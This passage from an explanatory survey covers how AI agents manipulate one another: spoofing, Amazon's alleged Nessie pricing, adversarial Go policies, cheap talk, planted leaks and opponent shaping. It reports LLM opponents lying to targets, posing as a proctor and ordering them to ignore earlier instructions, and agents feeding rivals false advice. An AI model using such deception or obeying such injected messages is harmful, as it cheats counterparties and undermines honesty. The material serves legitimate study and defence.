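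The developer of a learning trader can act earlier, during training. Byrd used the spoofing detector to shrink the learner's reward whenever its recent orders looked like spoofing, or to make such orders less likely. The average detector score fell from 0.76 to 0.07 or less, and profit fell from about $62,000 a day to between $20,000 and $22,000, but an honest policy in the same market earned only about $500. The book-readers still lost around $84,000 each per day on average, compared with less than $2,000 when the honest policy was trading. The learner may have found a milder form of spoofing that the detector missed. Byrd acknowledges that this method can only suppress behaviour that the detector recognises.

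### Project Nessie and prices as bait

A seller can also bait its rivals with a real price. Many online shops use programs that follow a competitor's price changes, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon exploited them with an algorithm code-named Project Nessie. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that, according to the complaint, Amazon began testing in 2010 whether other retailers tracked its prices. The algorithm then raised Amazon's price on products where it predicted that others would follow. Amazon kept the higher price if they did, and according to GeekWire, the algorithm returned the price to normal if they didn't.

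The FTC says that this brought Amazon more than $1 billion in extra profit, and that Amazon turned the program off when outside scrutiny was high and back on later (Fortune, 2023). Gizmodo dates the scheme to 2015–2019 and adds an allegation that other shops follow Amazon's price increases at least 20% of the time.

Testing price rises could be profitable even if rivals match only 20% of them. Suppose a seller makes 200 a day on a product. A price rise that nobody follows cuts this to 150, and one that rivals match lifts it to 270. If rivals respond within a day, five one-day tests produce four failures, which cost 200 in total, and one success, which earns an extra 70 a day and recovers that loss within three days. The seller can improve its odds by predicting which products rivals will match price rises on.

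Amazon says that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie. Its spokesman told Search Engine Land that the tool was meant to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low. He said Amazon ran it for a few years on a subset of products, found that it didn't work as intended, and scrapped it. Two programs that match each other's price cuts can push a price below cost, and one of them would have to raise its price to end the spiral. The two accounts therefore predict some of the same price rises. Evidence about how the algorithm chose products would help to distinguish them. Amazon's account implies that it picked products whose prices had collapsed, while the FTC's implies that it picked products whose other sellers would follow a price rise.

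A judge will hear the case without a jury, starting in late March 2027 according to Koenig (2026), in *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*. In October 2026 the judge refused to postpone the trial. A week later Amazon asked to have the Nessie claims removed, according to Riley (2026), in *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*. On December 4 economists for the two sides disagreed in court about the effects of Amazon's pricing policies, as Riley reported in *Amazon Hearing Spotlights Economics Of FTC's Antitrust Suit*.

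If the allegations are true, Nessie differed from spoofing in two ways. Shoppers could buy at the raised price, so the signal was genuine, and the shops whose programs followed the increase probably earned more at shoppers' expense. Those shops therefore have little reason to defend themselves, although they could do so simply by waiting a week before following. In the example, all five tests would then lose money for a week, and the seller would need 25 days instead of three to recover the cost.

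### Odd moves that beat a stronger player

A spoofer's victim is fooled because it can't see which traders will cancel their orders. In the board game Go, both players see the whole board, but one can still lead the other to misjudge the position. Researchers call a strategy an adversarial policy if it wins by making a particular opponent play badly.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program of the time, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Go players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers trained an adversary on games against a copy of KataGo that was no longer learning, and let it use KataGo's network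 to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The earliest version of the adversary used 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by tricking it into passing too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules that KataGo used. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones. KataGo failed to detect that the ring was about to be captured. The new adversary won about 96% of games when KataGo used far more search than it needed to beat any human, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

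Human amateurs could easily beat these adversaries, so the adversaries had found a blind spot in KataGo without becoming good at Go. Strong human players could learn the ring attack and use it to defeat KataGo without a computer's help. Self-play may have left the blind spot in place because KataGo had only faced an opponent that misjudged such rings in the same way.

### Training against the attacks

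David Wu, KataGo's main developer, began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The original adversary stopped winning, but further training produced a variant of that adversary with a bigger, more oblong ring. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary used a new method to beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at a lower search setting. It induced KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating the board stopped KataGo from capturing back.

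Tseng and colleagues built their own defence by training KataGo against the latest adversary, training a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeating this for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last one still won 42% of games at the highest search setting. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at a moderate setting but only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much. The training made attacks harder and more computationally demanding but did not prevent them.

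The last defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo's network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might explain why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A ring attack still beat it in 78% of games, so the old network design was not the only cause.

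In all this work, defending against one known attack took little computing power. Finding enough different attacks to train against took much more, 18 times as much as the defence in the arms race. Tseng and colleagues suggest developing faster ways to find attacks, or letting the defender keep learning while it plays.

Training against adversaries raises a different problem in games where the players share a reward, because an adversary can make its partner score badly just by not playing. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) presents a method that prevents this self-sabotage, so the adversary has to find real weaknesses. In Overcooked, a game about sharing a kitchen, the adversary exposed an agent that relied on both players moving around each other clockwise. Agents trained against these adversaries became more robust, but these games are far simpler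 than Go.

### The Poisoned Apple effect

An agent can also change what others do by making a new option available, without misleading anyone. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) describes two parties, Alice and Bob, who each choose a language model to bargain for them over a shared sum. A regulator first chooses among eight possible sets of market rules, always picking the one with the fairest predicted outcome.

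In the main example, four models are available at the start. The regulator chooses a market where the bargainers can exchange messages but don't know how patient the other is. Alice expects 0.49 of the sum and Bob 0.50. Alice then releases a fifth model. If the rules stayed the same, Alice would use it and get 0.51, while Bob would fall to 0.40. The regulator therefore switches to a market where the bargainers know each other's patience but can't exchange messages. Neither party wants to use the new model in that market, but its release has still raised Alice's share from 0.49 to 0.52 and lowered Bob's from 0.50 to 0.46.

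Alice's release doesn't fit the definition of manipulation used here, though the paper calls it that, because she doesn't exploit a flaw in how the regulator forms beliefs. Her release works more like a credible threat. The regulator would still switch if it learned her whole plan, because the new model really would have made the original market less fair, whereas a trader that learned which bids were fake would stop reacting to them.

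The example is also calculated, since no agent in the study decided to release anything. The researchers estimated payoffs from more than 80,000 simulated games between 13 language models, then computed what would happen as they added models one at a time. Across more than 50,000 such cases, one party often gained while the other lost. About a third of the time when this happened, neither party used the added model.

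Fees on fake orders or better detectors would not help here, because nothing is fake. The paper recommends that regulators update market rules as new models appear, and finds that leaving the rules unchanged makes the outcome worse by the regulator's own measure in about 40% of cases. But in the main example, Bob's payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.40 if the regulator leaves the rules unchanged, and to 0.46 if it updates them. Only keeping the new model out of the market would restore Bob's 0.50, and a regulator that did this routinely would also block useful models. The regulator could look more closely at releases it forecasts nobody will adopt, since fairness or efficiency tended to fall in those cases and to improve when at least one party adopted the new model.

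## False statements and planted information

A supplier could simply tell the retailer that demand is high, rather than place fake orders and cancel them in time. Game theorists call this cheap talk, meaning messages that take no money or effort to send and do not directly change anyone's payoff. A false message is as easy to send as a true one, so a listener has to judge it partly by what the speaker would gain from being believed.

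### What an interested speaker can credibly say

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a speaker can convey when its interests differ from the listener's. Suppose a supplier's agent knows next month's demand, θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, where 1 is a full warehouse. The retailer's agent doesn't know it and must choose how much to stock, a. The retailer wants its stock to match demand, while the supplier wants it to stock 0.1 more. Each side's loss is the square of the distance from what it wants:

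retailer's loss = (a − θ)²

supplier's loss = (a − θ − 0.1)²

The 0.1 is the supplier's bias, which makes exact reports impossible to trust. If the retailer believed them, a supplier that saw demand of 0.5 would report 0.6. If the retailer expected this and subtracted 0.1, the supplier would report 0.7, and so on.

Vaguer messages can still be credible. Suppose the supplier says "low" when demand is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above 0.3. The retailer stocks the average of the range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". The supplier then has no reason to lie. When demand is exactly 0.3, it wants a stock of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both 0.15 and 0.65, so it doesn't care which message it sends. It prefers 0.15 when demand is lower and 0.65 when demand is higher.

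This bias allows at most two messages. In *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT notes on cheap talk, Wolitzky (2024) uses the same condition to show that each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. Ranges of 0.3 and 0.7 fit between 0 and 1. Three ranges don't fit, because their lengths would have to be more than 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than 1. If the bias is 0.25 or larger, even two ranges don't fit, and nothing the supplier says is credible. Its messages also aren't credible whenever one side's gain is the other's loss.

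A retailer that takes reports literally gives the supplier far more control. The supplier reports demand plus 0.1 and gets exactly the stock it wants, except when demand is close to 1. With so small a bias, this retailer does quite well, losing about 0.01 on average, compared with 0.03 when it hears only "low" or "high". But it has no protection if the supplier's interests move further from its own. If the supplier wanted 0.5 more than demand, the retailer would lose about 0.17 on average, twice what it would lose by ignoring the supplier and always stocking 0.5.

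Lying works on agents that don't consider the speaker's interests. For example, competing agents in Vending-Bench Arena have given rivals false advice about suppliers, which works only on a rival that doesn't question why a competitor would help it.

Language models are fairly transparent in this game. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight models in the supplier's position. By default, the models generally stated the true number plus their own bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum, and telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. Some models could be strategically vague when the researchers told them how many ranges to use. The four reasoning models then stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of messages.

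The study's listener was a statistical program fitted to pairs of messages and true values, so it could correct for the models' exaggeration. Vagueness would only have cost the models money. It is still unknown how they would speak to a listener they could fool, but one that took their messages literally would have given them what they wanted in response to the same exaggeration.

### Lying scouts and lone true reports

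Anthropic's experiment with four scouts tested listeners instead. A Claude model made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, and one lied at a fixed rate, in ways that affected the decisions. Nobody told the model that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

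Two simple policies served as baselines. One averaged all the reports. The other excluded the liar once its reports had contradicted those of two other scouts. Suppose two scouts say that a route takes 20 minutes, the liar says 60, and another route takes 30. The first policy averages the three reports to 33 minutes and picks the slower route. The second drops the liar's report and picks the faster one.

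Accuracy fell as the liar lied more often. The Sonnet models dropped to 62%, while Mythos 5, the strongest model in the comparison, stayed near 85%. Newer models generally closed more of the gap between trusting everyone and detecting the liar perfectly, and the models ranked in the same order in four scenarios. However, the liar followed a script, whereas a strategic liar could report honestly until an important decision came up.

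Anthropic also tested the opposite problem, in which the one report that disagrees with the others is true. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. Facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the better one. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The agents talked and then voted, and the group succeeded if a majority chose the better option.

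In 400 trials per model, groups running on Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time, and groups on the other models succeeded between 17% and 36% of the time. Four agents voting at random would have reached the right majority 31% of the time, so discussion helped most groups very little. The facts were sufficient, since a single agent that had all of them was right in nearly every case. Some groups may have failed because an agent never mentioned its fact or dropped it once the others disagreed. But even when an agent does report its fact, the others have to trust that report over what they already believe.

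A general instruction to be more sceptical would help with the lying scout but make the hidden profile problem worse. An agent that discounts any report that goes against the majority will catch the liar but also dismiss the one colleague who knows something. An agent that gives lone reports more weight will listen to that colleague but also believe the liar. An agent could tell the two cases apart because the lying scout contradicts others who observed the same thing, whereas the colleague adds something the others had no chance to observe.

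*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), a study of models under pressure from users, borrows a distinction between sensitivity, which is how well an agent tells right challenges from wrong ones, and response bias, which is its general readiness to concede. Changing only the readiness to concede reduces one kind of error but increases the other (accepting wrong challenges or rejecting right ones). Mythos 5 did best in both of Anthropic's experiments, which suggests that it was better at telling reports apart, not just more or less trusting.

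*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error in more realistic tasks. Six recent models had to find a safe download among websites carrying malware, pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. An adviser running on GPT-5 had the right answer and sent either helpful or harmful suggestions. Without advice, the models' average success rates ranged from 67% to 74%. Helpful advice raised success by an average of 20 percentage points, and harmful advice lowered it by 41 points.

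The models could often tell good advice from bad, but they didn't apply that judgment unless asked. When the researchers asked them to rate the suggested action from −1 to 1, harmful suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54.

Robinson and colleagues then tried two defences. The simpler one, warning the agent that a suggestion might be manipulative, recovered 18 of the 41 points lost to harmful advice but gave up 16 of the 20 gained from helpful advice. The other asked the model, in three separate conversations, what action the advice recommended, how good that action was, and what it would do without advice. A formula then chose between the two actions, based on the agent's own ability and a running estimate of the adviser's usefulness. This recovered 36 points and gave up 17. By these figures, the agents did about as well as they would have with no adviser, although Robinson and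 colleagues present the defence as keeping most of the benefit of good advice. They attribute the lost benefit partly to the agents' already high success rates, which made the formula favour the agents' own choices. The exact trade-off is uncertain because there were only 24 tasks.

### An opponent trained only on profit

Unlike the advisers in those tests, the opponent in *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) had no instructions to mislead. The opponent ran on GPT-5.2, and a search program selected its instructions by profit. The program wrote several variants, played each against a fixed target, kept the most profitable ones and repeated the process, with a search depth of five. It used no labels such as "lie" or "attack".

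The opponent and target played four games, in which they could send each other messages before committing to a move:

- **Bargaining:** They split 100. Each has a cost of 30, so a deal leaves 40 to share, and without a deal both get nothing.
- **Auction:** Both value an item at 30. The higher sealed bid wins, and the winner pays its own bid.
- **Trade:** A buyer values a service at 80, and providing it costs the seller 40.
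- **Public project:** Each gains 70 if their secret contributions reach 100. Otherwise both get their money back.

In every game except the auction, the opponent can earn more than 40 from a deal only if the target takes a loss, which the target could always avoid by refusing. The opponent's average profits before and after the search are shown below for two of the six targets: GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and GPT-5.2.

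| Game | Against GPT-OSS-120B | Against GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 20.5 → 65.0 | 20.3 → 39.1 |
| Auction | 12.2 → 29.2 | 7.6 → 16.8 |
| Trade | 29.1 → 60.3 | 17.9 → 36.8 |
| Public project | 14.5 → 70.0 | 16.5 → 31.3 |

Profit rose against all six targets in all four games. In the public project, GPT-OSS-120B paid the whole 100 for something worth 70 to it, while the opponent paid nothing. In the bargaining game, the opponent averaged just under 40 against GPT-5.2, which makes GPT-5.2 look safer than it was, because GPT-5.2 itself averaged −13.1. Every deal creates 40 in total, so the two averages imply that 13 of the 20 games ended in a deal and that GPT-5.2 lost about 20 in each.

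Many of the successful messages were lies about the game. In bargaining, the opponent offered the target 5 out of 100 and claimed that a display error had swapped the two shares, so the target would receive 95. In the auction, it posed as a proctor and announced that bids above 3 were invalid. In the public project, it said that the system reliably recorded only the first contribution, so the target should pay nearly everything. It also used ordinary bargaining tactics, such as low opening offers, false urgency and questions about the target's lowest acceptable price.

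Wang, Politi and colleagues stress that the opponent did not rely mainly on prompt injection. However, their own catalogue includes messages from every game except the auction that order the target to ignore earlier instructions or strategies. Prompt injection can be hard to distinguish from lying, since a false statement about the rules and a fake instruction from the referee have much the same effect on a target that believes them.

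To harden the targets, the researchers collected each one's worst games, had the target summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, and put the list at the top of its instructions. In bargaining, GPT-OSS-120B went from an average loss of 25 to a profit of 7, and GPT-5.2 from a loss of 13.1 to a profit of 9.3. All six targets ended with a profit, though an even split would have given each of them 20. These results came from rematches against the same opponent. Preliminary tests against retrained opponents also went well for most targets, but some needed further rounds of training.

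Rules drawn from past losses may not cover tactics that nobody has tried. In the Microsoft project *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues searched for such tactics by having a model turn 2,500 Wikipedia articles into about 30,000 strategies for haggling over coffee beans. One buyer, using a strategy based on an article about neural networks, claimed that its wallet software was mathematically unable to pay more than $3 a bean. Other buyers cited an invented coffee treaty or told the seller that rising seas would flood its stock.

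The seller valued each bean at $4 and the buyer at $8, so any price in between benefited both. In 1,000 games between two GPT-5 agents without these tactics, every deal fell in that range. When the buyer used them, the seller took a loss in 0.5% of games if it ran on GPT-5, 0.2% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.1% on Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model.

Huang and colleagues suggest that strange tactics work because developers train models against tricks that fool people, so models haven't learned to resist tricks that no person would fall for. In their tests, models resisted familiar tactics such as appeals to authority. But false authority worked very well for the profit-trained opponent, including against GPT-5.2, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. How the tactics were selected probably matters more. Huang and colleagues' loss rates average over thousands of tactics, most of which may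 be useless, while the profit-driven search kept the few that worked on a particular target. A real attacker could do the same, and a 0.5% average would then be a poor guide to the risk.

### Deliberate leaks

An agent whose statements nobody trusts can try a deliberate leak, in which it puts false information where a rival will find it and believe it was meant for someone else. For example, it might leave a false price plan in a shared folder or write a misleading comment in a public code repository. The software's rules may not forbid this, and the rival can't easily ask for confirmation without admitting that it has read its competitor's notes.

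Apparent secrecy adds credibility because it seems to remove the motive to lie. A firm may announce a price cut to scare its competitors, but it would normally want a note to its own staff about the same plan to be accurate. Someone who reads the note therefore drops the skepticism they would apply to an announcement, when they should instead consider how likely it is that the note was planted.

Like fake orders, planted leaks work best when they are rare. Suppose a seller plans a price cut in 20% of weeks and always leaves a note about it for a rival to find. If the seller also plants a false note in 5% of the other weeks, 83% of its notes are still true. If it plants one in 25% of those weeks, only half are true.

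Some evidence suggests that language models give overheard information extra weight. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had two copies of GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimate differences between numbers of coloured circles. The second player saw a harder version of each picture. After guessing, it either received advice from the first player, which didn't have to be honest, or "spied" on the first player's actual guess. Both models moved further towards the spied guess than towards the advice. This was reasonable because the rules guaranteed that the spied guess was real, but it means the experiment doesn't show whether models would suspect a planted one.

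The same study gives some reason for doubt. When the scenarios were short and artificial, the better models discounted recommendations from interested speakers much as a rational listener would, with correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9, but the correlations fell below 0.2 on 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos. Reminding the models to consider the speaker's motives helped somewhat. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but a planted document would typically give even fewer clues about motive than an advertisement.

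In February 2011, Google revealed that it had planted false information to test whether Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was copying its results. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hiybbprqag*, Google invented about 100 searches that nobody would normally make, such as "hiybbprqag", and manually inserted a top result for each. eWeek reported that 20 Google engineers then made these searches on laptops running Microsoft's Internet Explorer and the Bing toolbar, and clicked on the planted results. Some of those results later appeared on Bing.

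*Google catches Bing in a sting* (Weintraub, 2011) describes how Microsoft's software recorded which results its users chose on Google and sent that information back to help rank pages on Bing. Microsoft did not deny this, according to NDTV, but its vice president Harry Shum called Google's test "a spy-novelesque stunt". The company said the data came from users who had agreed to share it and was one of more than 1,000 signals in Bing's rankings. The test can't show how much Bing relied on Google for ordinary searches, because a search engine has almost no other signals for a nonsense word.

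Google's test worked like a planted leak, although Bing wasn't a language-model agent and Google wanted to expose it, not degrade it. Clicks are useful evidence to a search engine because people usually click for their own purposes, not to influence its results. Google's engineers, however, clicked so that Bing would record it. A rival could plant harmful results the same way, and if the observer trains on what it collects, the false material can outlast the original leak. A unique falsehood also serves as a tracer, since a competitor that repeats it has almost certainly taken it from the source.

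### Cross-checking, reputation and proof

Honest messages are valuable even when nothing enforces them, so an agent that protects itself by ignoring everything it hears loses that value. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had small models play four kinds of repeated game with payoffs from 0 to 5. Letting both players send a one-sentence message before each round raised average payoffs by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round.

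An agent can easily check some false claims without judging the speaker. In the bargaining game, a few lines of code could compute the target's share minus its cost of 30 and reject any negative result, whatever the opponent said about display errors. This would have prevented every losing deal, but it would not have stopped the opponent from taking 39 of the 40 available. The check also doesn't help an agent whose estimate of a deal's value depends on what others tell it.

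For such an agent, a second source can help. Wolitzky describes a listener with two advisers who both know the truth. If the advisers agree, the listener acts on their report. If they disagree, it takes an action that both of them dislike, so neither can gain by lying alone. The scheme needs an action that is bad for both advisers, and it fails if they coordinate their lies. It also fails if one party controls both, like the attacker behind the three invented auditors, or if one adviser repeats the other, as many agents did when a false accusation spread through Microsoft's network. A second source also does not help in a hidden profile, where only one agent has the decisive fact.

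Reputation discourages lying when a speaker has future business to lose. Suppose a supplier gains an extra 30 from a lie, but the retailer then never buys from it again. If each later order would have brought the supplier 5, it loses by lying whenever it expects more than six further orders. The supplier will still lie if it is about to leave the market or can return under a new name. It can also tell the truth about small matters to build trust for one large lie. A retailer should therefore give a good record less weight when much more money is at stake than before.

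Anthropic points out that human institutions vary how much they trust different people. Courts, for instance, discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. Agents mostly lack such institutions and often meet with no shared history and no one to appeal to.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and the seller can prove it with a signed test report. If buyers paid the average of 2.5 for products without a report, sellers with products of quality 3 or 4 would publish theirs. Buyers would then know that a product without a report was a 1 or a 2 and pay 1.5, so sellers with products of quality 2 would publish too. Only products of quality 1 would remain without a report, and buyers would pay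 1 for them.

This works only if the buyer knows that a report could exist and treats its absence as a sign of low quality. A buyer's agent that assumes average quality when it sees no report will pay 2.5 for a product worth 1, even if the seller says nothing false.

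## Steering how a rival learns through ordinary play

An agent that ignores everything its rivals say may still learn from what they do, and a rival can choose its moves to influence what the agent learns. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. Player A wins a point from B if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Suppose A is a program that counts how often B has shown each side and shows the more frequent one, or heads if the counts are level. That would be a best reply to an opponent whose habits never change, but B knows the rule, so it predicts A's choice and shows the opposite.

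| Round | B's past heads and tails | A shows | B shows | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | Heads | Tails | −1 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | Tails | Heads | −2 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | Heads | Tails | −3 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | Tails | Heads | −4 |
| 5 | 2 and 2 | Heads | Tails | −5 |
| 6 | 2 and 3 | Tails | Heads | −6 |

A's counts are accurate, but it loses every round and is 100 points down after 100 rounds. Always showing heads against the same moves would have broken even. Because the counts are always close, adding a suitable amount of random noise to them would protect A by stopping B from predicting which side A will show.

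### What a no-regret learner can lose

Game theorists measure this kind of failure by regret, the difference between what a learner earned and what the best single action would have earned against the same opposing moves. A's regret after 100 rounds is 100. A learner is "no-regret" if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever its opponent does. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows how much a player, called the "optimiser", can earn by planning its moves against such a learner.

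Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, V. This is what the optimiser would earn in a single game if it could publicly commit to a strategy first, possibly a random mix of actions, and the learner then chose its best reply. In a long repeated game, the optimiser can earn an average as close to V as it likes against any no-regret learner. It plays the strategy it would have committed to, with a slight adjustment that gives the learner only one best reply, and waits for the learner to find that reply. Over T rounds this guarantees

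(V − ε)T − o(T)

where ε is as small as the optimiser chooses and o(T) is a loss that becomes negligible compared with T. The result assumes that the learner has no action that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats.

The optimiser can't do noticeably better than V in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, or in games where the learner has only two actions. In matching pennies, for example, V is 0, so a no-regret learner would roughly break even. With three actions, the optimiser can sometimes do much better if the learner is "mean-based", meaning it rarely plays an action whose total past payoff is well below that of the best action. Many popular learning algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts probability towards actions that have done well.

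Deng and colleagues prove this with the following game, in which the optimiser chooses the row and the learner the column. The first number in each cell is the optimiser's payoff and the second is the learner's. The 0.1 stands for a small number that, in their proof, shrinks as the game gets longer.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

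The optimiser profits only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If it committed to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner would prefer Mid. If it played Bottom exactly half the time, the learner could choose Right, but the optimiser's gains and losses would cancel out. V is therefore 0.

Over 1,000 rounds, the optimiser can do better by playing Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times. Suppose the learner always picks the action that would have earned the most so far:

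- In rounds 1 to 500, Left builds up a total of 50, Mid falls to −500 and Right stays at 0. The learner plays Left, and the optimiser earns nothing.
- In rounds 501 to 550, Left loses a point each round until its lead over Right is gone. The optimiser still earns nothing.
- In rounds 551 to 1,000, Right is ahead with 0. Mid is now the best reply and gains a point each round, but it starts from −450 and catches up only at the end. The learner plays Right, and the optimiser earns 2 a round, or 900 in total.

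In the first half of the game, the optimiser plays so that the action Mid gives the learner poor results. The learner then avoids Mid in the second half, when it would give good results.

The learner's regret is zero, because it earned 0 in total and no single action would have earned more. Swap regret, a stricter measure, reveals the mistake. It compares each action the learner used with the alternatives in just the rounds when the learner used it. In the 450 rounds when the learner played Right, Mid would have earned it 450. A learner designed to keep swap regret low would have moved to Mid, and Deng and colleagues prove that no optimiser can average noticeably more than V against such a learner. A known method converts any no-regret algorithm into one that keeps swap regret low. With only two actions, low ordinary regret already implies low swap regret, so the trick needs a third.

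### Leading a rival's pricing algorithm

Low swap regret limits the optimiser to V, but the learner can still do badly when the optimiser earns V. Suppose two firms sell the same product, production is free, and the market price is 120 minus their total output. If each firm responds as well as it can to the other, both make 40 units, the price is 40, and each earns 1,600. Now suppose one firm makes 60 units every day, whatever the other does. The other firm uses a learning algorithm and settles on its best reply, which is 30 units. The price drops to 30, the first firm earns 1,800, and the learner earns 900.

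When firms compete by setting prices, commitment has a different effect: it can raise both firms' profits at shoppers' expense. Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products, and each sells 40 units minus its own price plus its rival's price. If both respond as well as they can, each charges 40, sells 40 units and earns 1,600. If one firm holds its price at 60, the learner's best reply is 50. The first firm then sells 30 units and earns 1,800, while the learner sells 50 and earns 2,500.

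Amazon's alleged Project Nessie relied on rival shops using programs that followed Amazon's prices. A learning algorithm doesn't have to be programmed to follow a rival's prices, because it will learn on its own that raising its price is profitable.

An optimiser that doesn't know the learner's payoffs has to experiment to find the best commitment, and the learner can make this harder. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) describes a learner that works against the optimiser's experiments while keeping its regret within a budget it has set. For example, it could deliberately give a few poor replies, at a small loss, to hide its payoffs.

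Finding the best way to steer a learner can be hard even for an optimiser that knows both sides' payoffs and the learner's exact rule. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved that no fast algorithm can always come within a certain fixed loss per round of the best plan, unless P = NP, which would mean that many hard problems have fast solutions. Earlier work had shown this for multiplicative weights, and the new proof covers mean-based learners much more generally. It uses games in which the optimiser has to build up one of the learner's actions before profiting from it, much as in the 1,000-round example. Building up certain pairs of actions spoils the profit, so the optimiser has to find a large set of actions that don't conflict.

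This result gives learners limited protection. It applies to the hardest games, not small ones like the three-column example, and an optimiser that can't find the best plan may still find a profitable one. Planning is easy in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because the optimiser only has to play its best reply to the learner's current mix of actions in every round. Its total then falls short of the best possible by no more than the learner's regret bound.

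Even in those games the optimiser can earn a little extra, because the learner is slow to abandon bad actions and to respond to changes in play. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that the gain from the first delay grows in proportion to 1/η and the gain from the second in proportion to ηT, where η is the learner's step size and T is the number of rounds. Smaller steps therefore reduce the learner's loss from late responses but increase its loss from keeping bad actions. With steps of 0.01 over 10,000 rounds, 1/η and ηT both equal 100, or 0.01 per round, before multiplying by constants that depend on the game.

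### LOLA and the opponent's next update

An agent can also learn to steer others instead of following a preset plan. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced LOLA, the first well-known method for this kind of opponent shaping, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*.

An ordinary or "naive" learner treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two players' policies, and V₁ and V₂ are their expected payoffs, a naive player 1 adjusts θ₁ to raise

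V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

A LOLA player instead tries to raise its payoff after the opponent's next update:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Δθ₂ is the change the opponent is about to make. The symbol ∇₂V₂ is the gradient, the direction in which changing θ₂ raises the opponent's own payoff fastest, and η is the size of its step. When that step is small, the LOLA player's objective is approximately

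V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The first term is player 1's current payoff. The second is how much player 1 gains or loses from the opponent's next learning update. That update depends on θ₁, so player 1 can adjust its own policy to steer the opponent's learning to player 1's benefit.

Foerster and colleagues tested this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player either cooperates or defects. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

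Two naive learners ended up defecting and averaged −1.99 each. When a LOLA player met a naive learner, they averaged −1.28 and −1.54 respectively, so both did better, although the LOLA player gained more. Two LOLA players averaged −1.04 and mostly learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Cooperating with a tit-for-tat player brings a higher payoff, so a learner that follows its own payoff will move towards cooperation. Such shaping is hard to call manipulation, since the player is in effect trading its own cooperation for the other's.

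LOLA uses the opponent's policy or an estimate of it from behaviour, and is less effective with an estimate. In the Coin Game, two players collect red and blue coins, and a player loses two points when the other takes a coin of their colour. LOLA players with access to each other's exact policies took their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% when they estimated those policies.

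LOLA also looks only one update ahead and assumes the opponent is a naive learner. That assumption is wrong when two LOLA players meet. *COLA* (2022) describes their behaviour as "arrogant", because each assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt in return.

### Practising on an opponent's whole education

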